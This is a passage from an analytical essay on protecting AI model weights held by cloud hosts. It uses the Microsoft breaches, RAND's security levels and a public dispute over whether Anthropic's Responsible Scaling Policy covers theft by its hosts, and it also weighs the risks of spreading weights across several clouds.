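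Customer-held keys don't stop an attack of the second kind, because the program already has the decrypted weights. Confidential computing doesn't necessarily stop it either, since the flaw may be in the approved program itself. RAND recommends keeping any code that touches the weights small and simple, with as little outside software as possible. This would be hard for AI developers. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A limit on outgoing data would help more, because it applies whichever flaw the thief exploits.

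Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI add another risk. The published terms give Microsoft rights to the code that runs or adjusts OpenAI's models. If Microsoft's repositories hold that code, a break-in at Microsoft could expose it however well OpenAI protects its own network. The terms don't establish that Microsoft keeps copies where its other developers work.

### The host's own staff

Neither intrusion is known to have involved a disloyal employee. The closest either came to an insider attack was in 2021, when Storm-0558 copied an engineer's token and used Microsoft's corporate network while posing as that engineer. An AI company should worry about everything its cloud provider's staff can reach, even if it trusts all of them, because a hacker may take over their accounts.

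Microsoft's use of engineers in China to work on Pentagon systems is also a warning to AI companies. The public learned of it only from reporters, even though the Defense Department is a more powerful customer than any AI company.

RAND's report raises particular concern about "break glass" access, which lets certain staff bypass normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Experts told RAND that this access exists even in systems with several layers of encryption. The report adds that some departments with this access know little about technology, which makes them easier to attack. An AI company could ask its host exactly who has such access to the machines that run its models.

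Customer-held keys protect stored copies from the host's staff, but the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model is running. Limits on outgoing data are weaker than usual because the people who set them may be the ones stealing. The remaining option is confidential computing, which has to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. In 2024, RAND noted that existing versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

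### What did Anthropic promise about its hosts?

The fullest public argument about whether a cloud host counts as a threat concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in force in late 2025, Anthropic promised that models at a capability level called ASL-3 would be highly protected against most attackers. The promise covered criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

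Under those terms, Anthropic did not promise to stop an operation like Storm-0558's if a state targeted the company with it. It probably did not promise to stop one like Midnight Blizzard's either, because that group had chosen its target, even though its methods were common.

In November 2025, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even this limited promise. His reasoning ran as follows:

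1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, and Anthropic had not excluded them.
3. Their data centres run Claude, so a senior executive could give a team physical access to the machines and alter the access records.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50 per cent chance that at least one had a team capable of it. He gave no example of a cloud provider stealing a customer's model. His main objection was that the policy's wording didn't match what Anthropic was doing.

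Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then added that a May 2025 policy change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Another commenter, apparently Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover this threat at all. He said he knew of no teams at these companies whose job was to steal from partners, and doubted that executives would approve such theft unless AI became far more capable. He considered people at a host to be insiders if they had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000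 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access.

Part of the disagreement came from the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider as someone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who services the machines. Karnofsky had taken the term to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he admitted he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, the technician isn't one of the insiders the policy excludes, so Anthropic's promise might still cover a theft by the technician. Karnofsky guessed that such a theft would be quite difficult and Habryka guessed that it wouldn't be, at least with an executive's help, but neither could prove it in public.

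Habryka was right that a reader of the policy couldn't tell whether it covered the hosts. His claim that Anthropic was in breach is less certain, because it depends on technical protections that Anthropic won't describe. Anthropic's two replies are also in some tension, because if it was already protected against its hosts, it had little need to argue that the policy didn't require such protection.

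Anthropic has since replaced that policy. Under the old version, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far and report that Anthropic now defends some of the old commitments only conditionally. The 2025 text is therefore not a reliable guide for a customer or regulator who wants to know whether Anthropic protects its weights from its hosts.

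AI developers also don't publish which of RAND's security levels they meet, as the speaker in *Security* notes before giving a personal estimate. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of their defenses would help attackers. But a company could let an outside auditor inspect its arrangements with each host and publish only the level reached.

### Is email a fair test?

A company can have its email stolen and still protect model weights well, because hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly. A mail service, by contrast, has to give people the full text of their messages wherever they sign in from. RAND cites this limited need for access to explain why weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, whose details many more people have to know. Customers need only the model's answers, so a host can put the weights behind a program that outputs nothing else.

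The two breaches don't show that Microsoft would lose a customer's model weights, but they give reason to question whether those weights are really separate from the systems the hackers entered. Microsoft thought its signing keys were safe on an isolated network, and it still can't explain how one got out. Its test tenant was also supposed to be separate from its corporate one. An AI company that shares an identity provider, support staff or code repositories with the rest of its host's business has some exposure to failures there, and may not know how much.

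### Would AI companies do better on their own?

Most companies probably should not move their weights out of a hyperscaler's cloud because of the breaches. RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted platforms, since they are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones if they build their own. Standard cloud data centres already have the guards and access controls that RAND asks for at SL2. A developer that kept its weights on researchers' laptops would lose that physical protection. Any developer that left would have to provide its own guards and access controls, along with a sign-in system and staff to monitor it. At SL4, RAND expects a security team of about 100 people.

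The trade-off between a hyperscaler's cloud and a developer's own data centre changes when the attacker is a state. A hyperscaler has more and better defenders than an AI company, but it is also a more attractive target because one breach can expose many customers' systems. Storm-0558 needed only one key and one flaw to be able to access nearly any Exchange Online mailbox. A developer with its own data centre would avoid that shared risk, but a state seeking its weights would face a smaller and less experienced security team.

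The largest developers have a third choice, which is to rent the machines but control the encryption keys themselves. With separate hardware, confidential computing and a key system that doesn't rely on the host's tokens, they could use a hyperscaler's buildings and guards without depending entirely on its sign-in system. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars with one provider can reasonably ask for this, but small customers have to take the standard service.

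### Does using several clouds help?

Patience writes that using several clouds protects Anthropic, by which he means that its service keeps running if one supplier fails. But storing model weights in several clouds makes them harder to keep secret, because a thief needs only one copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model's weights to theft in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 5 per cent with one host and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, with three. Real hosts differ, and if one is much weaker than the others, it accounts for most of the risk, so adding it raises the total by more than the average suggests.

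Habryka thought Anthropic had made this mistake by adding Microsoft, whose data centre security he understood to be substantially worse than Google's or Amazon's. He said he wasn't at all confident of this. The two breaches are poor evidence for it, since neither hacking group is known to have entered a data centre or a machine that ran a customer's model. The breaches support a narrower worry about Microsoft's sign-in system, at least as it was in 2023.

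A developer can get most of the benefit of using several cloud hosts, while avoiding most of the risk, by spreading only the models it already sells across them. Customers need those models in many places, and a thief gains less from them because rivals soon catch up. The developer can keep its unreleased models with the one host whose protections it has been able to inspect. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI does this.
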